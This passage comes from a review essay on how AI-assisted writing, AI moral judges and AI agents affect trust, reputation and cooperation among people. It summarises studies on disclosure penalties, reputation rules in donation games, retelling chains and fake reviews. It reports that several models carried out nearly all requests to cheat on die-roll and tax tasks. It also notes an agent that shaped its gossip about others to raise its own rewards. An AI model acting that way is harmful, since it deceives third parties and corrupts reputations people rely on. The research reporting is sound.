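All of these penalties depend on readers knowing or suspecting that AI was involved, and senders have good reason not to disclose it. Zhu and Molnar's experiments are useful because they include readers who were told nothing about AI.

In November 2024, 647 American adults imagined receiving an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you message, a nanny's job application, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague, and ChatGPT had written all four. One group then read that Alex had written the email word by word. Another read that Alex had generated all of it with AI and changed nothing, and a third read that Alex might have done either. The fourth group read nothing about how the email was written, as is usually the case with real emails. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence.

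On a scale where 0 is roughly the average rating, Alex scored 0.39 as the author and −0.94 as someone who had used AI. The disclosure penalty is how much worse people judge a sender when they learn the sender used AI than when they believe a human wrote the same text. Here it was about 1.7 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of social psychology. Participants who had no information about who wrote the text gave Alex 0.43, which is not statistically different from the score for a human author.

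Participants who knew that it could be either gave Alex 0.13. Zhu and Molnar interpret this with a simple formula, in which *p* is the probability that AI wrote the message:

impression under doubt = (1 − *p*) × impression of a human author + *p* × impression of an AI user

The three scores give a *p* of about 19%. Yet 46% of the same participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. The 19% may understate their suspicion, because a reader who thinks AI quite likely might still give Alex the benefit of the doubt. It is better read as a measure of how much suspicion affects their judgement. Participants also guessed that only 34% of the people close to them had ever used AI for messages, although *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people heavily overestimate others' use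 relative to their own.

The implied probability was lowest for the cover letter, at 14%, even though clients on Freelancer.com soon learned to discount tailored proposals. Those clients had money at stake, while a participant in an online survey reads only one letter and doesn't hire anyone.

Seven months later Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment with 654 new participants and less formal messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports the same pattern. This time participants also estimated how much thought the sender had put in and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. Differences in these estimates fully accounted for the penalty, which supports the idea that readers treat effort as evidence of care. Participants who knew nothing about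 the message's origin assumed as much thought had gone into it as those who believed a person had written it.

People who often write with AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. Molnar writes in The Conversation that they were slightly more lenient when they knew the sender had used AI. As truth-default theory would predict, experience with the tools does not seem to prompt doubt by itself. According to Dolan, Molnar next wants to find out what does. Possible triggers include high stakes, as in grading or hiring, and a bad personal experience.

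Readers may become suspicious, since AI-written text has spread since the participants responded in late 2024 and mid-2025. Participants were also judging an imaginary Alex, with nothing at stake. The size of the penalty probably doesn't carry over to ordinary use either, because the Alex who used AI sent a whole message unedited, and few people who write with AI do that.

### Readers send more money to people who use AI secretly

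Zhu and Molnar gave everyone the same text, so they could show that readers don't penalize hidden AI use, but not whether it helps the sender. To test that, researchers have to compare what people write alone with what they send when AI is available. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale comparison of this kind in Britain.

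In the main study, 1,501 adults each considered three political questions. For each question, they rated their agreement, noted their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the notes or the full text, and participants could edit it until it reflected their view. They edited only 23% of these paragraphs, mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. Saving effort can't explain this preference, because they had already written a paragraph themselves.

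Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without hearing anything about AI. On scales of 0 to 100, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points friendlier and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions when they used AI, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. Readers also judged them to be more educated, richer and much more likely to be native English speakers. Writers said they were happy to seem clearer but generally did not want AI to change how their politics, emotions or background came across. They sent the text anyway, and in a follow-up study, warnings about these effects did not lead writers to edit more.

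The most direct evidence on trust comes from a trust game that Röttger and colleagues ran in June 2026. Each of 802 new readers saw four of the paragraphs and decided how much of 20p in real money to send to each writer. Readers sent 1.56p more, about 8% of the stake, to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. The difference was 0.58p where AI had changed the impression of the writer only a little and 2.49p where it had changed it a lot.

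The extra money can't have been a reward for better character, because every writer in the main study produced both kinds of paragraph. It is harder to judge whether the extra money was a mistake, since sending too little to an honest but clumsy writer is also a mistake. Röttger and colleagues conclude that distortion drives the effect. But AI changed impressions most where people's own writing was weakest, so the large advantage in those cases may arise partly because readers were no longer penalizing bad writing. That would benefit some honest people, including those who struggle with formal English.

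Even so, AI made people harder to tell apart on 22 of the 29 measures. Writers who seemed unconfident on their own gained about 18 points of apparent confidence from AI, while those who already seemed confident gained under 3. If strangers all seem confident, informed and friendly, readers can't use those impressions to decide which of them to trust.

### Suspicion of people who write for themselves

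Using AI thus increases readers' trust in a sender if they don't know about it and reduces that trust if they do. A sender who thinks only of the next message will use AI without disclosing it, although the experiments that Lee reviews suggest that senders lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they admit it themselves. If readers became suspicious of messages in general, they would also suspect people who don't use AI, as on Freelancer.com.

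Two preregistered experiments by Cao and Li, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026, tested how signs of AI involvement affect a message's perceived sincerity. As Lee describes the experiments, the participants were mostly Chinese students aged 18 to 24. In one experiment, 546 of them played an instructor reading a student's apology. In the other, 561 played a teacher reading a letter of thanks. The messages carried clear signs of AI involvement, ambiguous signs or none. The clearer the signs, the less sincere the message seemed. Differences in these signs accounted for about 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings for apologies and 9% for thanks, after controlling for the other factors the researchers varied. Both effects are sizeable, and apologies were again no less affected than thanks.

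Some participants had first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation. They were more suspicious of the next message they read, even though it carried no sign of AI, and their suspicion made it seem less sincere. When the message was a letter of thanks, their suspicion also made them less willing to return the kindness. Cao and Li call this a sequential replicant effect.

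This result differs from the one in 2019, when mentioning AI did no clear harm to hosts whose profiles sounded human. The Airbnb readers had ten profiles to compare, so they could direct their suspicion at the ones that sounded most like AI. Someone reading a single letter may doubt it because there is no other text to suspect. If so, suspicion will do most damage in one-to-one messages. But this explanation is a guess, and students playing a role just after watching a video about AI are not much like people hearing from a friend. The experiments also don't show how long the suspicion lasts.

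Zhu and Molnar's formula gives an idea of the consequences if it does last. With their scores, a person who writes every word themselves gets 0.39 from a reader with no suspicion. If readers come to think that AI wrote half of all messages, that person's score falls to −0.28. Someone who uses AI secretly also gets −0.28, but would get −0.94 by admitting it. Growing suspicion therefore reduces the benefit of hiding AI use, but admitting it still scores lower than hiding it. People who don't use AI lose just as much as those who hide it. The formula leaves out the risk of exposure and treats the penalty as fixed, so it shows only the direction of the incentives.

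University teachers may be among the first readers to have become suspicious of AI use. Molnar told Dolan that vigilance among instructors can turn into paranoia, and pointed to a growing number of lawsuits against American colleges by students who had failed courses or faced expulsion over suspected AI use. Teachers have unusual reasons to be suspicious, because they mark work that students must do themselves. A friend who wrongly suspects that AI wrote a birthday message is unlikely to mention it, so the sender has no chance to deny it and may never learn why the reply was cool.

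The penalty may also shrink as AI becomes ordinary. In the 2019 study, people who thought that AI had written every profile trusted the hosts no less, and still distinguished the appealing ones from the rest. When everyone uses the same tool, readers can't infer anything about a particular person from its use. This is reassuring for profiles, because guests mostly want to know whether the house is clean and the host honest, and can judge the description whoever worded it. It is less reassuring for apologies, because readers who assume that a chatbot wrote every apology may stop resenting the senders but will need other evidence that they are sorry.

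## Reputation when AI judges and retells what people did

If letters and apologies reveal less about their senders, strangers have more reason to ask what those people have done. Clients on Freelancer.com gave more weight to work histories after AI made tailored proposals easy to produce. But AI increasingly shapes accounts of past conduct too. People ask chatbots whether someone behaved badly, shopping sites use AI to condense thousands of reviews into a paragraph, and a chatbot can write a convincing restaurant review for someone who has never eaten there.

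### The donation game

Theorists usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. One player, the donor, can pay a cost *c*, say £1, to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit *b*, say £5. Someone who gives help once and receives it once ends up £4 better off, so a group in which everyone helps does well. But each donor would do better by accepting help and refusing to give it, and the recipient can't retaliate because the two never meet again.

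Reputation can solve this problem. Observers judge the donor to be good or bad, and the next person who could help the donor acts on that judgement. A donor who refuses to help then saves £1 today but loses £5 later. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) proves that selfish players can sustain cooperation in this way if the game has no known end and *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*, where *γ* is what £1 in the next round is worth to a player now. With these amounts, that £1 must be worth at least 20p now. A group in which nobody helps is also stable, because a lone helper pays and gets nothing back.

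### Four rules for judging a refusal

Almost any observer approves of helping a good person and disapproves of refusing one. The rules that theorists compare differ in how they judge someone who helps or refuses a person with a bad reputation. Suppose Ben, who is known for never helping anyone, asks Ana for money. If Ana refuses, she may be selfish, or she may be declining to reward someone who takes advantage of others.

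| Rule | Ana's reputation if she helps Ben | Ana's reputation if she refuses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

The last column gives the approximate share of encounters in which donors help in an evolutionary model from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). In the model, 100 simulated people play the donation game repeatedly, with a benefit five times the cost. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only people with good reputations, and tends to copy whoever is doing better. Everyone shares the same opinion of each person, 1% of judgements are wrong, and 1% of intended donations fail.

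Shunning does so badly because it makes bad reputations spread. Ana gets a bad name whether or not she helps Ben, and so does anyone who later deals with her. Under image scoring, people who refuse to help cheats lose their own good names, which discourages them from holding anyone to account. Simple standing avoids both problems, but someone who helps everyone, including Ben, gets as good a name as someone who is choosy. Indiscriminate helpers can therefore become common, and people like Ben can exploit them. Under stern judging, Ana would lose her good name by helping Ben, so people do better by being choosy. The rule is harsh, though, and the model counts only how often people help, not what a community loses if a charity worker gets a bad name for feeding a thief.

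### The rules that language models apply

Pires and colleagues gave 21 language models 43,200 prompts to find out which of these rules people would be following if they took their moral judgements from chatbots. In each prompt, the researchers described a donor who helped or refused a recipient, told the model whether it had previously considered the recipient good or bad, and asked for a one-word verdict on the donor. They varied the wording, the names and what the recipient needed, such as money or food.

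Every model except Llama 2 7B, a small, early model, generally approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing one. Their judgements differed in cases like Ben's. Most approved of a donor who helped him but varied in how often they approved of one who refused, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. In the evolutionary model, judgements in that range produce cooperation levels of about 0.5 to 0.75. Newer and larger versions of most models were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning, and Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule about people with bad reputations.

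A model's lapses in easy cases can affect cooperation more than the rule it follows in hard ones. GPT-4o's judgments were close to the simple standing rule, but it sometimes approved of donors who had refused to help a good person, and this was enough to bring cooperation in the simulation down to a low level. Nearly all the models also judged the same act differently depending on the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names. Context made a larger difference than names, and verdicts were less consistent when the prompt didn't specify what someone needed help with.

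Instructions can change the rules models use to judge people, though not always sensibly. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all the models in this test moved towards image scoring, which produces less cooperation than simple standing when everyone shares the same reputations. Instructions to clearly reward helping and discourage refusal led the models to judge refusers more harshly. Vaguer appeals to conscience had less predictable results. When asked to imagine being the donor, Phi-4 rated justified refusals more favourably, but Llama 3.1 8B moved towards shunning. When asked what would happen if everyone judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B rated every donor as bad, including those who had helped good people.

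The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and accepts its verdict without question. Few people are likely to defer to it so completely, so the cooperation figures are useful for comparing rules but not for predicting how people will behave.

### When observers hold private views

Stern judging goes from best to worst when people form their own opinions of each other. Suppose Carla thinks Ben is bad and Dev thinks he is good. If Ana refuses to help Ben, Carla approves and Dev disapproves. If she helps him, their judgments are reversed. Either way, they now disagree about Ana too, and will go on to disagree about anyone who deals with her.

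Suppose two stern judges start in complete agreement and each misjudges 1% of acts. After judging everyone once, they disagree about 2% of people. After ten rounds they disagree about 17%, and after fifty about 43%. The figure keeps rising towards 50%, the rate expected if each judged by tossing a coin. Two observers who use image scoring never disagree about more than 2%, because they consider only whether Ana helped and don't need to agree about Ben.

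The simulations fit this reasoning. Of the models that Pires and colleagues compared under both conditions, Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced the most cooperation when reputations were shared, but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both conditions.

People could use the same chatbot and still disagree. Carla and Dev could ask it about Ana and get opposite answers because they had told it different things about Ben. A single public record would solve that problem, but any mistake in it about Ben would affect how everyone who used it judged him.

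### Tests of newer models

Newer models have superseded the 21 that Pires and colleagues tested. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also no longer the latest. In their three-player game, each player can contribute to a pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. Their mathematical analysis shows that under all the most robust judging rules for such groups, observers approve of contributing and disapprove of refusing when both other players are good. Under these rules, they also accept a good player's refusal when exactly one of the others is bad.

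Wei and colleagues had each model judge every situation 50 times, with neutral letters in place of words like "cooperate". Both models approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing almost regardless of who the other players were, much as in image scoring. When told that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders, the models became more willing to accept refusals, but mainly when both of the other players were bad. If only one was bad, they still usually disapproved of refusing.

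Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation reliably. This also casts some doubt on whether newer models are still moving towards simple standing, although the two games are too different to compare closely. But they assume that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. Where people hold private views, a model that judges by image scoring may do less harm than a more discerning one.

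Indirect reciprocity also requires someone to act on the judgement. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played a 20-round game in which each player gains by cheating the other, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The models cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with partners the researchers had described as cooperative, and in 41.5% with partners described as competitive. The partner's actual behaviour mattered far more. Cooperation averaged 91.2% with generous partners and 17.7% with exploitative ones. A false reputation is therefore likely to do most damage in a first encounter, which is often the only one strangers have.

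### What survives retelling

Most people who hear about Ana's refusal will hear about it second-hand. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) examines what happens when AI systems do the retelling. The researchers built chains of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told each agent to pass on the important parts of the message it had received. One message was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details from the article across 100 separate chains.

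On average, 8.8 of the details, or 34%, remained at the end, and the article shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always remained, but the result of the council vote remained in only 30% of chains. Quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt tended to disappear within one to three steps. In the original article, a councillor who voted against the plan warned that it would go over budget. Only 1% of people who read a retold version could identify him. Overall, they answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original.

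If the same happens to reports about people's conduct, they will lose much of what a fair judgement requires. Suppose Dev writes that Ana seems to have refused to help Ben, apparently because Ben had cheated Carla. If the retelling drops the doubt and the reason, the reader learns only that Ana refused to help Ben. The reader can't tell whether the refusal was justified, and so has to rely on image scoring even if they would prefer another rule.

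Retelling also made texts more alike in how certain they sounded. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to completely certain. After retelling, the gap between the most and least assertive versions narrowed by 87.5%, and all ten sounded moderately confident. Retelling would therefore make a vague rumour sound firmer than it should and a wild accusation sound milder. Readers rated the retold passages as more credible than the originals, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for a tentative version and 0.9 for an assertive one.

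Moral condemnation rarely survived. Of the posts in which someone described leaving a job in disgust, 4% still expressed mainly disgust at the end of the chain, and 61% had become hopeful. Anger survived in 94% of cases, but that share fell to 59% when a final agent rewrote the message for a human reader. Softening an angry complaint about a colleague might protect someone who did nothing wrong, or it might prevent the next victim from being warned.

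Few messages pass through 100 AI systems, but the fragile details were gone after a few steps. The models were also told to share the important parts, which encourages cutting, and other models might cut differently. People also drop sources and doubts when they retell stories. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test chains of people for comparison, so their results don't show that AI is worse than ordinary gossip. Readers did notice some of the changes, finding the retold news article less informative and the retold personal posts less genuine.

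### Gossip among AI agents

Language models can also maintain reputations without a central record. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, each agent was a language model instructed to maximise its own long-term payoff in the donation game. No pair met twice, and only the recipient saw what the donor did. Under these conditions, agents running on six of the eight models never helped anyone, while those running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini helped 8% and 36% of the time.

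Zhu and colleagues then let recipients post public messages about donors, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Helping rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model. An agent that never helped anyone received less and less help as complaints accumulated. In another test, two agents refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. Agents running on most of the models still earned more than the liars, because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

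When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents agreed on what the digits meant, and several models did worse even then. This makes the losses in the retelling chains more worrying, because gossip that includes only who did what may sustain less cooperation than gossip that also includes the witness's opinion of it.

*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among AI agents, is less encouraging. It found reputation much less effective than repeated play with the same partners. The models cooperated less with agents that had helped in the previous round than with agents that had no history, and giving them more information about a partner's past made the results slightly worse. The way the experimenters described that past may partly explain this. Even so, gossip seems to work in some designs and not in others,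 so it is unsafe to assume that any given group of AI agents will keep useful reputations.

An agent whose rewards depend on its reputation may also learn to manage that reputation. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* by Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), an agent learned to predict how its actions and its gossip would affect its own later rewards. In populations that used the simple standing or stern judging rules, it earned 99% of the reward that full cooperation would have brought. This is good news when helping others is the only way to keep a good reputation. But the agent also chose what to say about others based on what increased its own rewards, which matters to anyone whose reputation depends on such an agent's reports. None of these experiments put a real person's reputation at stake.

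### Fake reviews and invented reviewers

Online reviews are a reputation system in which most of the judges are strangers too. Faking them was profitable long before chatbots could help. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on 1,500 products whose sellers had sought fake Amazon reviews through private Facebook groups. Those sellers' unit sales rose by 27.2% on average, while honest competitors lost sales. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, an analysis of the same marketplace, distinguishes the harm fake reviews do by misleading buyers about a particular product from the harm they do by making buyers trust ratings in general less.

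*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) looks for the effects of AI-written reviews because the reviews themselves are hard to identify. The researchers used 13.8 million reviews posted in 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site for rating businesses. Trustpilot verifies some reviews by linking them to a confirmed transaction or experience, which makes them harder to fake. The researchers compared verified and unverified reviews of the same companies just before and just after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. Anything that affected both kinds of review equally, such as a bad week for deliveries, would cancel out.

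In the seven days after such an event, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star ratings and fewer five-star ratings. New models accounted for most of the change, and price cuts for little of it. The shift was largest for the companies with the fewest and the most reviews. Lerman and colleagues think firms were probably using AI to attack competitors more than to praise themselves, although Trustpilot's filters may simply have caught more of the praise. Some genuine customers may also have found it easier to write a complaint with a better chatbot. The changes were small in percentage points, and the method can't show how many reviews AI wrote. It captures only the extra activity after each event, in reviews that Trustpilot had not already removed.

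AI summaries can give fake reviews more influence. Amazon's system summarises what reviewers said about the themes they mention most often. As Zhai and Ching (2026) explain in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, people who are paid to praise a product tend to mention the same general merits, while real buyers mention more varied things. Fake reviews are also longer, so they are more likely to mention a common theme. The researchers found that products likely to have fake reviews got summaries more favourable than their star ratings would suggest. After Amazon introduced the summaries in 2023, the sales ranks of these products improved by about 20%, while those of products that Amazon sells itself, which rarely have fake reviews, worsened by about 10%.

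The researchers had to infer which products had fake reviews, so other differences between the products could explain some of this. But the bias in the summaries disappeared among expensive products, as we would expect if fake reviews were the cause, because fake reviews for those products cost more to buy. The AI produces this bias even though it correctly reports what reviewers mention most, and Zhai and Ching warn that making such systems more accurate would make the bias worse.

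Invented identities threaten reputation more directly than false reports do. In the donation game, Ben helps others only because his next partner would learn if he refused. If he can return under a new name, with a plausible history and a few invented friends to vouch for him, he loses nothing by refusing. Zhu and colleagues' experiment tested a mild version of this with two colluding agents, but one person with a chatbot could run hundreds of accounts. Communities can protect themselves by treating every newcomer as if they had a bad reputation, but this penalizes honest newcomers for what Ben did, unless there is some way to prove that each account belongs to a different person.

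## AI agents and mediators acting between people

The risk of a bad reputation deters people from acting badly only if the reputation attaches to the person responsible. If an AI agent lies about a used car's history while selling it for the owner, the buyer could blame the owner, the software or the company that made it, and may end up blaming none of them. The owner may also feel less guilty than someone who told the lie in person.

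### Why norms need someone to blame

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated how punishment might sustain a norm. Twenty players repeatedly had the chance to cheat, which gained the cheat 3 points and lost each of the others 1. Anyone who saw the cheating could punish it, which took 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. Cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeded a third. But a player who left the punishing to others kept those 2 points and was protected almost as well. Players with higher scores were imitated more, so the willingness to punish tended to die out and cheating spread.

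Axelrod then let players punish anyone who had seen cheating and ignored it. As before, punishing someone took 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the person punished. Punishing a cheater was therefore better than looking away if the chance of being penalized for looking away was above two in nine. With this extra rule, which he called a metanorm, the norm against cheating survived. But researchers who later rebuilt the simulation could get the opposite outcome by running it for longer or slightly changing its parameters.

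Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, analysed the same problem mathematically in 1992. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that people who punish cheats benefit everyone, so if punishing requires a sacrifice, people who cooperate but never punish can exploit those who do. Some people gain enough from punishing to do it anyway, such as a shopkeeper who chases thieves away from her own shop, but this alone cannot make punishment common. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishing those who fail to punish can solve the problem, but that it can also sustain almost any other rule, including a harmful one. People could enforce a taboo on harmless AI help in the same way as a norm against lying.

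Much everyday punishment, such as a cool reply or a bad review, takes little effort, which makes norms easier to sustain. But people still need to know whom to punish, and these models assume that witnesses know who did wrong. A buyer who suspects a software error may hesitate to punish the seller. Doubt about who is to blame also weakens the metanorm, because a bystander can ignore the matter without looking bad when nobody can be sure there was anything to punish.

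### Cheating through an AI agent

Conscience prevents a good deal of cheating without anyone having to punish it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether conscience still does this when people have a machine cheat for them. In their first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while the rest had to instruct a simple program to do it.

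| Who reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | State what to report for each number on the die | 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Choose honest, partly inflated or always-six examples | 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

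Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without spelling out a dishonest request. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when I roll a one". This explanation fits the differences between the three programs, but it doesn't explain why honesty fell to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not expected. Having a machine make the false report seems to make cheating easier even for people who explicitly ask for it.

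The 15% honesty rate may make intentional cheating look more common than it was. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Some participants may have wanted a compromise between accuracy and profit. Outside the laboratory, though, a vague goal can lead an AI agent to deceive people whether or not its owner intended it.

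In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. The researchers expected delegation to be more popular when the instructions could be vague, but about half the participants delegated with each program, so people did not seem to be seeking an excuse to cheat. Many still cheated when the instructions could be vague, and honesty rates were much the same as in the first experiment.

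People now instruct AI agents in ordinary language, much as they would a human assistant. When 390 participants wrote such instructions, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people. The agents' responses differed far more than the requests did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

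Köbis and colleagues then repeated the test with a task where participants declared their earnings and paid a 35% tax to the Red Cross. This time, participants did ask machines to cheat slightly more than they asked people to, intending to declare 83% of their income through a machine and 85% through a person. The models followed about 60% of the requests to cheat fully. Across the two tasks, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money.

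Someone who needs a human accomplice for a dishonest act risks a refusal, and the person who refuses may tell others. Software that obeys removes both risks, so dishonesty can increase even if nobody's character gets worse.

These models are several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often. An explicit ban on the particular act, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best at the time. In the die task, the three newer models tested still mostly cheated after general reminders about fairness. Such bans are hard to use in practice, because developers cannot foresee every kind of cheating and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

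### When delegation does no harm

People also delegated selfish acts to each other long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants chose someone to divide money on their behalf, and tended to choose whoever gave the least away. But in the paper's own experiment, people behaved more cooperatively when they delegated to artificial agents. They played a game in which group members risk a shared loss unless they contribute enough between them.

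Even secret delegation does not always hurt the other person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports experiments in which participants delegated 41% of their decisions to a language model when their partners couldn't tell, and expected others to do the same. Payoffs were still about the same as when everyone knew they were dealing with a human. When participants knew they faced the model, they were no less generous if their partner had chosen to delegate than if the model had taken over at random, so they evidently felt no need to punish delegation.

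Well-behaved AI agents might still cause problems in the long run. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents an evolutionary model in which delegating to moral AI can raise cooperation at first. But delegating also changes how others respond and what each kind of person earns, which can make people with cooperative preferences rarer and eventually reduce demand for moral AI. The population changes because some kinds of people do better than others, not because delegating makes anyone less moral. This is a theoretical possibility that would be hard to detect in short experiments.

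### Blaming the AI for a failed conversation

Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, studied how message recipients assign blame. They had 113 students message a partner by phone and try to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script, either agreeing with the student or refusing to settle. Some students used WhatsApp, and the others used Google Allo, a since-discontinued messaging app that suggested short replies.

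When the talks failed, students on WhatsApp assigned their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average, compared with 64% on Allo. Students took about the same share of responsibility themselves on both apps, so most of the difference went to the AI. Students on Allo also trusted the uncooperative partner more than students on WhatsApp did. When the talks succeeded, the AI received almost no credit.

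The partner never sent a suggested reply, so the AI had not written any of the messages that blocked an agreement. Students seem to have treated the AI's presence as a reason to go easier on the partner, who was fully responsible. In Axelrod's simulation, if punishment shrank in proportion to blame, a cheater would lose 6.9 points instead of 9. Cheating would then be worthwhile until the chance of punishment reached 43%, up from 33%.

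This experiment is only an illustration. Only the students on Allo could assign responsibility to "AI", and adding any third option to the form might have drawn some blame away from the partner. The two apps also differed in other ways, and each group whose talks failed had just 24 students. Still, the result fits what Khadpe and colleagues later found, that readers learn less about a sender's character from a message with an AI label, whether the message is kind or unkind. They suggest this explains why AI can absorb some of the damage when a conversation goes badly.

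### Crediting people for the good behaviour of bots

People can also give credit to the wrong party. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) extended the trust game so that two candidates competed for a selector's points. In each round, the selector had 10 points and could keep them or give them all to one candidate. Points given to a candidate tripled to 30, and the candidate returned as many as they had privately decided to. Before choosing, the selector could ask each candidate a question and read the answers. Players met in new combinations each round, so nobody could build a personal reputation.

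In some groups, half of the candidates were bots running GPT-4o, and the researchers did not tell the participants. The bots returned 19 points on average, and the human candidates returned 11. Selectors chose humans and bots about equally often, even though the bots' answers were more than twice as long and an observant selector could have learned to choose whoever wrote more. Selectors learned that candidates could be generous, but they did not learn to tell which ones were.

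In the first round, selectors expected human candidates to return 11.8 points, which was close to what they actually returned. By the last round, selectors expected 13.7 points but humans returned only 9.7, so a selector who gave the points to a human was on average slightly worse off than one who kept them. In groups without bots, selectors' expectations stayed about right.

Jiang and colleagues then ran the game with labels showing which candidates were bots. Selectors preferred humans at first. When they gave their points to anyone, they chose a human 59% of the time in the first two rounds, but only 42% in the last five. With labels, selectors missed out on an average of 2.7 points through poor choices, compared with 3.9 without them. The labels helped selectors learn how generous the bots were, but didn't clearly stop them from overestimating the humans.

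Jiang and colleagues warn that untrustworthy people could exploit this mistaken trust until trust itself collapses. Trust did not collapse in their experiments, which lasted nine or ten rounds. Selectors gave their points to someone in 86% of rounds with hidden bots and 93% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The human candidates did not become clearly less generous either. But the results show how a stranger could benefit from a good impression that bots created, which is the reverse of a careless user making everyone else's letters look suspicious.

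Labels also have a drawback, because they show people whom they can mistreat. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which participants readily exploited artificial partners that they expected to be cooperative. Cohn and colleagues found, according to the 2022 delegation paper, that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine instead of a person. Accurately labeling a company's chatbot could therefore make customers less honest. Whether people then treat each other worse is a separate question.

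### Suggested replies in ordinary chats

Many AI intermediaries only help people word a message and don't take over a decision, and the evidence on these is more favourable. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue. Their app suggested replies to both people, one or neither, and recipients could not see which messages were suggestions. On average, suggested replies made up about 14% of the messages sent.

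People who sent more suggested replies came across as more cooperative, and their partners felt closer to them. The researchers randomly chose who received suggestions and used that to estimate the effect of sending them, so the result does not merely reflect friendlier people liking such tools. The partners' own messages also became more positive. The estimates are imprecise. But in a later trust game by Röttger and colleagues, readers sent more money to people secretly using AI, which suggests that newer models can have a similar effect when real money is involved.

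By contrast, the more participants thought their partner was using AI suggestions, the less cooperative and more domineering they found that partner. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). As with the Airbnb profiles, though, some people may have suspected AI because they already disliked their partner.

In another experiment, with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues varied the tone of the suggestions. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's suggestions did, even though people could ignore them. A company that designs such a tool can therefore influence how thousands of people treat each other.

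### Rewording political arguments

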